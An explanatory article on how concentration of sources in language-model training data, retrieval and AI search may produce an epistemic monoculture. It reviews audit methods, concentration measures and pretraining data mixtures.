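# Source Concentration in What Language Models Know, and the Risk of an Epistemic Monoculture

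## What are source concentration and epistemic monoculture?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, get most of their factual claims from text that people wrote, and some websites and publishers supply far more of that text than others. Source concentration is the degree to which a few sources supply most of the text, the claims or the citations. Epistemic monoculture is a state in which many people rely on the same source of belief, or on sources with the same faults, so they make the same errors. If a few sources shape what models produce, and most people get their answers from a few models, a mistake in those sources could reach nearly everyone at once, including the people who would otherwise have caught it.

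### From web page to answer

Most reference works name the Nile, at about 6,650 kilometres, as the longest river in the world. A minority of geographers favour the Amazon, because a river's length depends on which headstream one starts from and where one says the sea begins. If a model asked for the longest river answers only "the Nile", the Amazon could have been lost at any of the several stages that produced the answer.

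Web pages that name the Nile outnumber those that name the Amazon, partly because many of the Nile pages copy the same few reference works. To make pretraining data, a developer collects a very large body of such pages, filters out duplicates and apparent spam, and sets weights for how often the model will see the rest. A page shown three times carries three times the weight of a page shown once.

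In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 passages beginning "the longest river in the world is" continue with the Nile and 5 with the Amazon. For each prediction, the training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is then −(0.95 log *p*(Nile) + 0.05 log *p*(Amazon)), which is smallest when the two probabilities are exactly 0.95 and 0.05. A model that learned this perfectly would reproduce the proportions of passages in its training text, which need not match the weight of the evidence. Real models generalise across passages instead of counting them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that this further disadvantages minority versions,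 because training favours patterns that are frequent and easy to generalise.

Developers then train the model further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer a short confident reply to a hedged one, the Amazon's 5 in 100 shrinks. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review earlier work and identify this later training as the cause of narrower output that researchers have found most consistently. The temperature *T*, a setting applied when the model answers, can narrow the output further. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 0.5, a split of 95 to 5 becomes 99.7 to 0.3.

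Everything so far produces parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. Many products add retrieval: they fetch documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, work this way. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) points out that this moves the work of selecting and evaluating sources from the user to the model. Retrieval therefore adds another round of selection, which can favour different sources. When Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages that ranked in the top five of the ordinary results for the same questions.

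A model that retrieves pages still draws on its parametric knowledge, because the same weights govern what it writes about those pages. In the health audit, 20.8% of all statements were uncited factual claims. A reader cannot tell whether such a claim came from the weights or from a page that the overview didn't cite. According to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite, people who see an overview click on fewer links and rarely check it against its sources.

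### When a model treats something as settled

A model's default answer is the version of a fact that it gives across rewordings of a question and repeated samples, without mentioning a dispute. Showing that the model treats the matter as settled requires this consistency, so a single reply of "the Nile" is not enough. To test for a default answer, a researcher writes *R* rewordings of the question, draws *S* answers to each, and computes the share of the *R* × *S* answers that give that version and mention no rival.

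Rewording the question and sampling repeatedly both matter. "What is the longest river?" presupposes that there is one, while "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" suggests that the answer is disputed, so a model may mention the dispute under one wording and leave it out under the other. Repeated sampling picks up rarer answers that a single reply can miss, provided the temperature is high enough for them to appear. Peter and colleagues used 64 rewordings of an open question about solutions to climate change and sampled each 50 times at a temperature of 1, which gave 3,200 answers per model. They were studying the range of topics that came up, but the same method would work for the Nile question. An answer counts as a default when its share is close enough to 100%, and the exact threshold is a matter of convention.

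A default answer can be right, and for most questions we would want a model to have one. Peter and colleagues grant that narrower output is not a problem in itself, since later training also removes errors and abuse. But *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a system can give a correct answer and still narrow its users' access to knowledge if it keeps producing one framing or explanation where several are valid. Defaults may therefore be wrong, or they may crowd out other answers that are also right. Evidence for one of these complaints is not evidence for the other, and the worry about uncorrected mistakes rests mainly on the complaint about error.

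### Four kinds of concentration

"Concentration" can refer to the training text, the models' answers, the citations that AI search displays, or people's choice of model. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings, although concentration can be high in any one of these areas and low in the rest.

Source concentration and epistemic monoculture can each occur without the other. Suppose a model learned nearly all it can state about rivers from a single encyclopaedia, which set out the cases for both the Nile and the Amazon as the longest river. Its sources would be about as concentrated as possible, but its answers would still report the dispute. Now suppose the training text were spread evenly over a thousand independent websites, 600 favouring the Nile and 400 the Amazon. With the temperature set close to zero, the model would answer "the Nile" every time, so a 60 to 40 split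 in the sources would become 100 to 0 in the answers.

The citations that an AI search system displays can differ from both, so they are a rather poor guide to where an answer came from. A system might attach the same three publishers to every health answer even though the model wrote the answers largely from its weights, which reflect a much wider body of text. The health audit gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Overviews leaned towards commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%). They derived that estimate by correcting an automated classifier against 100 hand-checked statements.

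If everyone used one assistant that learned from varied text, cited widely and laid out disputes with care, people's choice of model would be totally concentrated and the other three hardly at all. The opposite case, in which people use several assistants that tend to make the same errors, is more troubling. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Those models are now old, but the result shows why spreading use evenly across assistants doesn't guarantee independent answers.

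### The word "monoculture"

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. A farmer who plants a single crop variety in every field gets the highest yield in a normal year but risks losing everything to one pathogen. Spiro traces the idea into finance, where Andrew Haldane and Robert May described in 2011 how institutions that share the same risk models build up holdings that look diversified until they all fail together. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally modeled the risk for algorithmic decisions, in which many institutions rely on the same algorithm. A bias that would have been limited to one institution then affects the whole system, and no single institution can diversify it away. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build products on.

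When applied to knowledge, monoculture concerns beliefs instead of decisions. Spiro defines epistemic monoculture as the loss of cognitive diversity that follows when human forecasters defer to AI systems with shared failure modes. Spiro argues that this is harmful because averaging many people's estimates cancels their errors only if the errors are roughly independent. Two related terms describe narrowing, with or without error. Generative monoculture is a model's output being much less varied than the data it learned from, and knowledge collapse is a progressive narrowing of the ideas people can easily reach. The farming metaphor fits knowledge imperfectly, because people benefit from sharing a reference, while wheat doesn't benefit from growing next to identical wheat. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some standardisation helps people coordinate and communicate. Schools, books and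 search engines encouraged uniformity long before language models did, but Sourati and colleagues argue that readers still had to absorb and adapt what those sources offered, whereas a language model supplies finished reasoning. This may be true of only some of the ways people use the models.

### The argument as a chain

Put as a series of premises, the case for concern runs as follows.

1. A few sources supply a large part of the text that models learn from, or of the pages that AI search retrieves.
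2. Where sources conflict, models adopt the versions of those few as their default answers.
3. Models from different developers err alike, so that switching from one to another does not help.
4. People defer to the answers, taking them over without checking them against anything independent.
5. Errors then go uncorrected, because the people who might have noticed them consulted the same models.

The numbered items depend on one another less than their order suggests. Models could make similar mistakes even if they drew evenly on many sources. Spiro names similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, along with overlapping training data. Finding that the training text is well spread across sources would therefore not rule out the risk. Likewise, if one provider had nearly all the users, it would matter little whether its rivals shared its mistakes.

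Deference is harder to leave out of the argument, because three identical and mistaken models do no damage to collective knowledge if people treat their answers as leads to check. Spiro's own, shorter version of the argument has three conditions: models have systematic biases, the biases correlate across models, and people absorb them. Spiro found support for the first two but could not detect the models' biases in human forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. The test had little statistical power and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so it remains unclear whether other people absorb the biases.

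The premise about uncorrected errors may be the hardest to establish, because it involves a comparison with what would have happened without a monoculture. Correcting the published length of the Nile required only a few geographers willing to survey the river again, rather than millions of independent minds, and some way for their result to reach the reference works. A monoculture does its harm if it discourages those few geographers or keeps their result from spreading.

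### How many people ask, and which models answer

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing a Bloomberg report of early December 2026). In February, OpenAI reported 900 million. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT's weekly count is stricter because it leaves out people who use the app only once or twice a month.

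AI Overviews have an even larger number of users. Agnoli and colleagues put it at 2.5 billion a month, citing a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for the company's I/O conference in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the same figure from the conference, as the number of users whom overviews "reach". The figure is therefore Google's own count, and it includes people who were shown an overview at the top of a search page, whether or not they wanted it or read it.

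Measurements from outside the companies are lower but growing fast. The audience-research firm Comscore found that 35% of desktop users and 29% of mobile users visited an AI assistant in June 2026, up from 25% and 12% in January 2025 (Keys, 2026). In a YouGov survey cited in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, 58% of Americans who search with AI said they used it to find information more often than a year before. People use assistants for much of the same work as search engines. OpenAI's 2025 study of its own traffic found that 73% of queries were unrelated to work, and *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT* (Palazzolo and Holmes) describes most of these as a substitute for a Google search. Yet ordinary search has not shrunk. Alphabet reported in October 2026 that Google queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years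 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

Use has meanwhile become less concentrated among providers. *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of prompts in the United States fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. Sensor Tower and Apptopia, which measure app users or app market share, found a similar pattern. *ChatGPT全球市占率首度跌破50%，AI助手市场进入“三强鼎立”* (Sina, 2026) describes Sensor Tower's measure, the share of monthly users of assistant apps worldwide, and *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's breakdown by provider. Fortune (2026) reports the Apptopia figures.

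| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comscore: US prompts, seven assistants | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Sensor Tower: monthly app users, worldwide | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Apptopia: app market share | Early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not reported |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared shares, fell from a little over 0.52 in January to about 0.36 in June for Comscore's seven assistants. Its inverse can be read as a number of equally large providers, which rose from 1.9 to 2.8 in the American market. Comscore draws on an opt-in panel of 500,000 to a million people and, as Rijo notes, published no margins of error for these series.

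All three measures leave out AI Overviews, which run on Gemini and reach people who have never opened an assistant. Guaglione reports that overviews appeared on 39.4% of Google desktop searches in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview in which Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, put its search-like queries at about 20% of Google's volume. If the desktop rate held for all Google searches, there would be about 39 overviews for every 20 search-like queries to ChatGPT. This ratio is rough because the definitions differ. Even so, Google's models probably write about two answers for every one from ChatGPT on questions that people would once have typed into a search engine, although ChatGPT leads every ranking of assistants.

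## How do search-engine audits measure source concentration?

Researchers were measuring source concentration on search engines for years before ChatGPT, and people who study AI systems have adopted most of their methods. An algorithm audit sends chosen queries to a system from outside and analyses the results. Auditors have to work from outside because search companies don't share their ranking rules or their records of users' queries.

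### Running an audit

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, audited Google's Top Stories, the box of news links that often appears at the top of a results page. Each day in November 2017, they picked out stories with broad societal impact from Google Trends, Google's public list of rising searches, and took the most popular relevant query for each. This gave them 188 different search terms. Auditors have to select queries in some way like this because nobody outside Google can draw a representative sample of real searches, and the selection greatly affects the results. Vincent and Hecht (2020), in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, mention several estimates by search-marketing firms of the share of results pages that link to Wikipedia, which range from 34% to 99% depending on the queries.

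The same query can also bring up different results for different people. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) had 200 Google users and 100 Bing users run the same searches, and attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalisation. They then created their own accounts and varied one feature at a time. Only being logged in and the location of the computer's IP address had a measurable effect; browser and search history did not.

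Some variation in results has nothing to do with who is searching. The engine updates its index, its data centres hold slightly different copies, and the company tests changes on live traffic. One search can also affect the results of the next. When Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" from Boston and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the shop's branches in Hawaii. The effect disappears if the searches are ten minutes apart.

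To control these factors, many auditors use virtual agents, programs that operate a browser as a person would. According to *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (2021), agents let auditors run systematic experiments in realistic conditions without the cost of recruiting people. Trielli and Diakopoulos ran theirs from a server in Ohio, logged out and with no search history, and saved the three links in the Top Stories box once a minute for 24 hours per query. Vincent and Hecht had their software imitate both an iPhone and a Windows desktop, and found that Wikipedia appeared less prominently on the phone. In *Web search in Latin America* (2026), Kerche, Hafner and colleagues varied location and language separately. They put questions about 1,901 news events to Google, Bing and Yahoo from the country concerned and from the United States, in English and in the local language.

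The auditor then reduces each link to its domain, so that money.cnn.com and cnn.com count as one source. Domains are a convenient but rough stand-in for authors. Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents*, found that YouTube supplied 87% of Bing's top ten video results for English queries. Counting domains treats YouTube as one source, even though a great many people and companies upload to it. The opposite error occurs when several domains carry the same text. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, describe how large Brazilian outlets republish articles from the BBC's Brazilian service, much as they would use a news agency. A domain count would treat these copies as separate sources, although they would all repeat any mistake in the original. This second error is more serious for anyone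 worried about shared mistakes, because it makes sources look more independent than they are.

The last step is to count the links. Trielli and Diakopoulos counted an impression every time a link appeared, so 6,302 links produced 927,494 impressions. Other audits compute an incidence rate, the share of results pages with at least one link to a given domain. A domain's incidence rate is usually much higher than its share of all links, because a page has about ten links and only one has to lead to that domain for the page to count.

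### The measures

Let xᵢ be the number of citations that domain *i* receives, U the number of domains that receive any, x̄ the mean number of citations per domain, and pᵢ domain *i*'s share of all citations. For a search engine, a citation is a link in the results.

- The concentration ratio CRₖ is the sum of the *k* largest shares.
- The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, familiar from the comparison of assistants, is here HHI = Σ pᵢ², with 1/HHI as the effective number of domains. HHI equals the probability that two citations, drawn at random with replacement, go to the same domain.
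- The Gini coefficient, in the form given in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), is G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄). It adds up the differences between all pairs of domains and scales the total so that 0 means perfect equality.
- Hill-Shannon diversity is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) interprets it as the number of types in a perfectly balanced collection that would be equally diverse. It gives rare domains more weight than 1/HHI does.
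- Jaccard similarity compares two sets of domains, A and B. It is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of domains in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose a search engine cites two domains ten times each. It then adds eight more domains and cites each of them once.

| | Gini | CR₂ | HHI | Hill-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains, ten citations each | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 2 |
| The same two, plus eight cited once | 0.51 | 71% | 0.27 | 5.4 |

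In the lower row, each of the 16 pairs of one large and one small domain differs by 9 citations. The Gini formula counts every pair twice, so the differences sum to 288. Dividing 288 by 2 × 10² × 2.8 = 560 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.51.

By every measure except Gini, the additions made the engine less concentrated. Users now see ten sources instead of two, and the two leaders have a smaller share of the total. Gini rises because it compares the cited domains with one another, and the eight new ones get far fewer citations than the leaders. It suits a publisher who wants to know how unequally the engine spreads attention over the sites it lists, but Hill-Shannon diversity is a better measure of how many sources users depend on. HHI is probably the most relevant measure of the risk that people will pick up the same errors, because it gives the chance that two randomly chosen citations lead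 to the same domain. CRₖ is the easiest to explain, but it ignores every domain below the top k.

Ranking the queries in the Top Stories audit by Gini would make the one with a single source look the most balanced. For "united nations", the only source was the United Nations' own website. Gini was 0 because it measures inequality among the sources that appear, and there was only one, while HHI was 1, its maximum. The query with the highest Gini, 0.849, was "rex tillerson", the American secretary of state, who was then rumoured to be leaving office. It had 38 sources, of which the New York Times had 41.3% of impressions and CNN 33.9%. Those shares put its HHI between 0.28 and 0.35.

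The same problem affects comparisons between systems that return lists of different lengths. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that traditional engines returned an average of 7.3 domains per query and AI search systems returned 3.4, yet the AI systems had lower Gini coefficients.

### One query at a time, or all together

An auditor can compute any of these measures for each query and average the results, or pool the citations from all queries and compute the measure once. The two procedures can give opposite impressions. Imagine three search engines that each answer 100 queries, always with ten links to ten different domains. On any single page of results the three are indistinguishable, with a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 0.10. Pooled over the 100 queries, they look like this:

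| | Gini | HHI | Hill-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten domains every time | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Five domains every time, plus five new ones | 0.49 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Ten new domains every time | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Pooling reveals the repetition only if the auditor uses a suitable measure. The Gini coefficient is 0 both for the engine that shows everyone the same ten domains and for the one that never repeats a domain, but their effective numbers of domains differ by a factor of 100.

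Real results resemble the middle row. Hernandes and Corsi collected 143,976 results from Google's News tab in March 2024, for 2,298 trending queries in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. Within single queries, Gini averaged 0.32 and HHI 0.09, and in 40% of queries no outlet appeared twice. When they pooled the queries, Gini was 0.822, and 2.1% of the outlets, about 90 out of 4,296, supplied half of all results. A person who looked up one story would have found a reasonable mix of outlets, but would have kept seeing the same outlets if they got all their news through Google.

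Hernandes and Corsi emphasise the high Gini, but their pooled HHI was only 0.005, which corresponds to 200 equally common outlets. Half of the outlets appeared five times or fewer, and a long tail like this raises Gini however large the top outlets' shares are. Pooling the three countries also lowers HHI, since a Brazilian newspaper and a British one seldom compete for the same query. The concentration ratios for each country are easier to interpret. The top ten outlets had 21.5% of results in the United States, 28.7% in Brazil and 35.8% in the United Kingdom, so a small group has a large share, but most results come from other outlets.

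Hernandes and Corsi also weighted the results by position, because people mostly click on links near the top, and obtained a Gini of 0.919. This figure probably overstates the effect of position. They wanted the top three positions to carry 55% of the weight, but their printed equation for the rate of decay would give those positions about 95%.

Top Stories was more concentrated than the News tab. Trielli and Diakopoulos counted 678 sources over the month, and the top 20% of them received 86% of impressions. Twenty outlets accounted for just over half of impressions, and three (CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for 23%. CNN appeared for 106 of the 188 search terms, while 313 sources, many of them local news organisations, appeared for only one. The difference between Top Stories and the News tab may come from the product, from the queries (hard news in 2017, about half sport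 in 2024) or from a change in Google's ranking, and the two audits aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Their averages for single queries aren't comparable either. Trielli and Diakopoulos found a mean Gini of 0.58 per query, while the later audit by Hernandes and Corsi found 0.32. But Trielli and Diakopoulos recorded each query 1,440 times in a day, and Hernandes and Corsi recorded each one five times over 15 hours. An auditor who records results for longer finds more sources that appear only occasionally, which tends to raise the Gini even if the engine's behavior doesn't change.

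Kerche and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring repetition across queries. They take two different responses, draw one news outlet at random from each, and compute the probability that the two match. They average this probability over all pairs of responses, and the inverse of that average is the effective number of outlets. For the three imaginary engines it would be 10, 20 and infinity. On Google, English searches from the United States about events in the nine Latin American countries had an effective number of 124 outlets, while searches from the country itself, in the local language, had 76.5. On average, only 41.3% of the outlets that search engines showed these local users were domestic.

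### Wikipedia, and whether another engine helps

Wikipedia was the most prominent website across general searches. In January 2018 Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*, ran six categories of query on Google from 40 simulated locations in the United States. Wikipedia appeared on 90% of results pages for controversial topics, 81% for trending queries and 77% for the most popular ones. It appeared less often for medical queries (45%) and where companies compete for customers, in insurance (29%) and loans (25%). Other sites led in those three categories, such as WebMD for medicine and the bank Wells Fargo for loans. Each category had only 10 to 20 queries, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Location made almost no difference. How often Wikipedia appeared differed by a median of one percentage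 point between urban and rural areas, rich and poor areas, and Democratic and Republican areas.

Vincent and Hecht extended the audit to Bing and DuckDuckGo and to mobile phones, and found Wikipedia on 81% to 84% of results pages for common queries and 67% to 72% for trending ones. But the most common queries were "facebook", "youtube" and "amazon", and most people who type those want to reach the site rather than read about it. A Wikipedia link on the page is therefore weak evidence of what the searcher learned. An experiment by McMahon and colleagues, which Vincent and colleagues describe, is better evidence that people rely on Wikipedia. When the experimenters hid Wikipedia links from Google users, the rate at which they clicked on any result fell from 26% to 14%.

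In *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines*, Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues (2022) examined whether people who switch from Google to another search engine see different sources. They compared the top ten results for 3,537 trending queries in Germany and the United States on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Metager, a German engine that combines results from others. Wikipedia was the most frequent domain on every engine in both countries. In Google's American results, it supplied 1,892 links for 1,865 queries, or about one link in ten. This is consistent with Wikipedia appearing on most results pages, so "over 80% of pages" and "10% of links" can describe much the same situation.

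All four engines were about equally concentrated, with pooled Gini coefficients of 0.77 to 0.79 in Germany and 0.73 to 0.76 in the United States. But Google and Bing concentrated on mostly different domains, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.28 in Germany and 0.25 in the United States. Two lists of ten domains with four in common would score 4/16, or 0.25, so someone who switched from Google to Bing would have found mostly new domains. Switching from Bing to DuckDuckGo or Metager would have changed the domains much less, with similarities between 0.63 and 0.70, because both draw partly on Bing's index.

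By these numbers, the premise that changing providers doesn't help was false for search engines in 2022, provided the new engine had its own index. The similar Gini coefficients could not have revealed this, because concentration measures don't depend on which sources an engine returns. Two engines could have identical Gini, HHI and Hill-Shannon values without sharing a single domain.

### What the counts cannot explain

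An audit shows which sources a search engine favours but not why. Diakopoulos wrote in CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) that the dominant outlets might have mastered search optimisation, or that Google's algorithm might rank them higher for other reasons. They might also publish more. Hernandes and Corsi found that each additional article on a topic raised an outlet's chance of appearing in Google's results for it by 10.4%.

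A baseline can partly separate the search engine's selection from the supply of articles. To get a baseline for political leaning, Trielli and Diakopoulos ran their queries through GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world, and found 2.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet. In Top Stories the ratio was 3.2, so most of the tilt was already present in what outlets had published, and Google's selection added to it. A finding that three outlets get 23% of impressions should likewise be compared with the share of relevant articles those three produce.

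The measures also don't account for source quality. In the British and American data, the outlets that supplied half of Google's news results had higher credibility ratings than the rest, but Hernandes and Corsi attribute this to the outlets' popularity. The Daily Mail, which scores 0.38 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, appeared more often in British results than the Guardian, which scores 0.75. If an engine replaced a hundred careless sources with ten careful ones, concentration would rise by every effective-number measure, but users might well be better informed.

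Auditors may soon rely less on guesses about queries and causes. Kerche and colleagues point out that the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, that designation gives vetted researchers the right to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism.

### From links to claims

Much of this method carries over to a language model that answers from its weights. The auditor still has to choose questions, hold the settings constant and repeat each question, using a fresh conversation in place of a clean browser. Results for single questions can still differ from pooled results. But the model returns no list of links, so the auditor has no domains to count. If the auditor asks for sources, the model generates more text, and the sources it names may not be the ones it learned the fact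 from.

Researchers therefore count claims instead of domains. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups claims by meaning and applies Hill-Shannon diversity to the groups, as a search-engine auditor would apply it to domains. Claims are harder to count, though. Software can tell that two links lead to cnn.com by comparing characters, but a person or a program has to judge that "the Nile is the longest river" and "no river is longer than the Nile" mean the same thing.

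The number of answers sampled also affects the measurement. A page of search results has about ten links, but a researcher can sample a model indefinitely and has to decide when to stop. Suppose one model can make 20 different claims on a topic and another can make 500. A sample of 100 claims may include nearly all of the first model's claims but will miss most of the second's, so the gap between them will look smaller than it is. *What and Whose Knowledge?* addresses this using the number of claims that appear exactly once or exactly twice in the sample. If many claims have appeared only once, a larger sample would probably turn up new ones.

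Counting claims also doesn't show how many sources they came from, because the count is the same whether a model learned a claim from one source or from many that agree.

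## How concentrated are the sources in pretraining data?

Web text comes from very many sites, and no single one dominates. C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, contains 365 million pages. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common site, the New York Times, supplied less than 0.05% of them. Developers usually measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's patent site supplied the most tokens, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) had also found, but its share was below 0.05% too.

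The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index cannot exceed the largest share, because Σ pᵢ² ≤ (largest pᵢ) × Σ pᵢ and the shares sum to 1. For C4, the index is therefore at most 0.0005, so the effective number of sites is at least 2,000. The equivalent figure for Google's News tab was 200.

Most corpora of this kind start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) counted the domains in a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from this archive and found 14.7 million with fewer than 1,000 documents each and only 18,500 with more. Those 18,500 domains could hold a large part of the text, but the counts don't show how much.

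Other corpora look less even. Elazar and colleagues found that google.com supplied over 5% of mC4-en, a collection of 3.9 billion English documents. They also report that the preprint server arXiv was responsible for more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, a 2023 reconstruction of the training data for Meta's Llama. That can't be right as a count of documents, because 12% of RedPajama's 930 million documents would be over 110 million papers, and arXiv holds a few million. The chart beside the claim counts tokens, which is more plausible because papers are long, but 12% still looks too high for the whole corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used arXiv papers from RedPajama that came to 21.4 billion tokens, about 2% of RedPajama's trillion. The 12% is probably a share of only those texts whose web addresses RedPajama recorded. Even at 2%, arXiv's share would be some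 40 times that of the largest site in C4, because RedPajama's developers added the papers deliberately instead of relying on a web crawl.

### Reading some sources more often than others

The simplest way for a developer to concentrate a corpus is to train the model on some sources several times and on only part of others. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which it trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the proportions for each source.

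| GPT-3 source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The number of passes over a source is its share of training times 300 billion tokens, divided by its size in tokens. For Common Crawl this is 0.6 × 300 / 410 = 0.44. For WebText2 the same calculation gives 3.5, which doesn't exactly match the published number of passes. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better training data.

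Weighting raised Wikipedia's share of the mixture fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. A typical Wikipedia passage got 3.4 / 0.44 = 7.7 times the weight of a typical passage from the crawl, which matters most for subjects that few other sites cover. Suppose a minor river appears in 10 Wikipedia passages and 100 crawl passages of the same length. Wikipedia accounts for 9% of the available text about the river, but after weighting it supplies 34 of 78 readings, or 44%. A source that makes up 3% of the whole mixture can therefore supply nearly half of the training text about an obscure subject.

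DeepMind made a similar choice for its model Gopher. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the team set Wikipedia's weight at 2% so the model would see all of it once.

Newer mixtures treat Wikipedia differently. The Allen Institute for AI published the Olmo 3 family of models along with their training data. The numbers of passes below are averages, calculated by dividing the tokens used in training by the tokens in the pool.

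| Olmo 3 source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in training | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
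| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The average over the whole pool is 0.64 passes, so Wikipedia received almost no extra weight, and its share was about 70 times smaller than in GPT-3. The repeated data was mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of tests. This method favours sources that improve scores on the chosen tests, and their tests emphasised mathematics, code and science.

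Encyclopaedias still matter. The 0.04% covers only the copy of Wikipedia that the team added separately. Common Crawl also contains Wikipedia, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists wikipedia.org among Common Crawl's most frequent domains as of December 2025. Ettinger and colleagues also explain that a small, valuable source may have little effect among trillions of tokens, so they prefer to save it for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses selected text. Their midtraining data includes Wikipedia in another form.

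### Filters and what they prefer

Three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages, but the team filtered them heavily. Simple rules against spam, adult content, very short pages and non-English text removed 84.6% of the original 252.6 billion documents. The team then removed duplicates, sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality with a classifier.

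The pages such a classifier scores highly depend on its examples of good text. GPT-3's developers kept pages that resembled reference corpora they considered high-quality. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly chatbot conversations, plus plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and the bad examples were a sample of web text. Olmo 3's classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that read like helpful answers, whether or not the answers are right.

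The score then determines how often the model sees the page. In one example, Ettinger and colleagues discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times, the most copies they allowed for any page. If the topic stays the same size, that top slice grows from 5% of the text to 7 × 5% = 35%.

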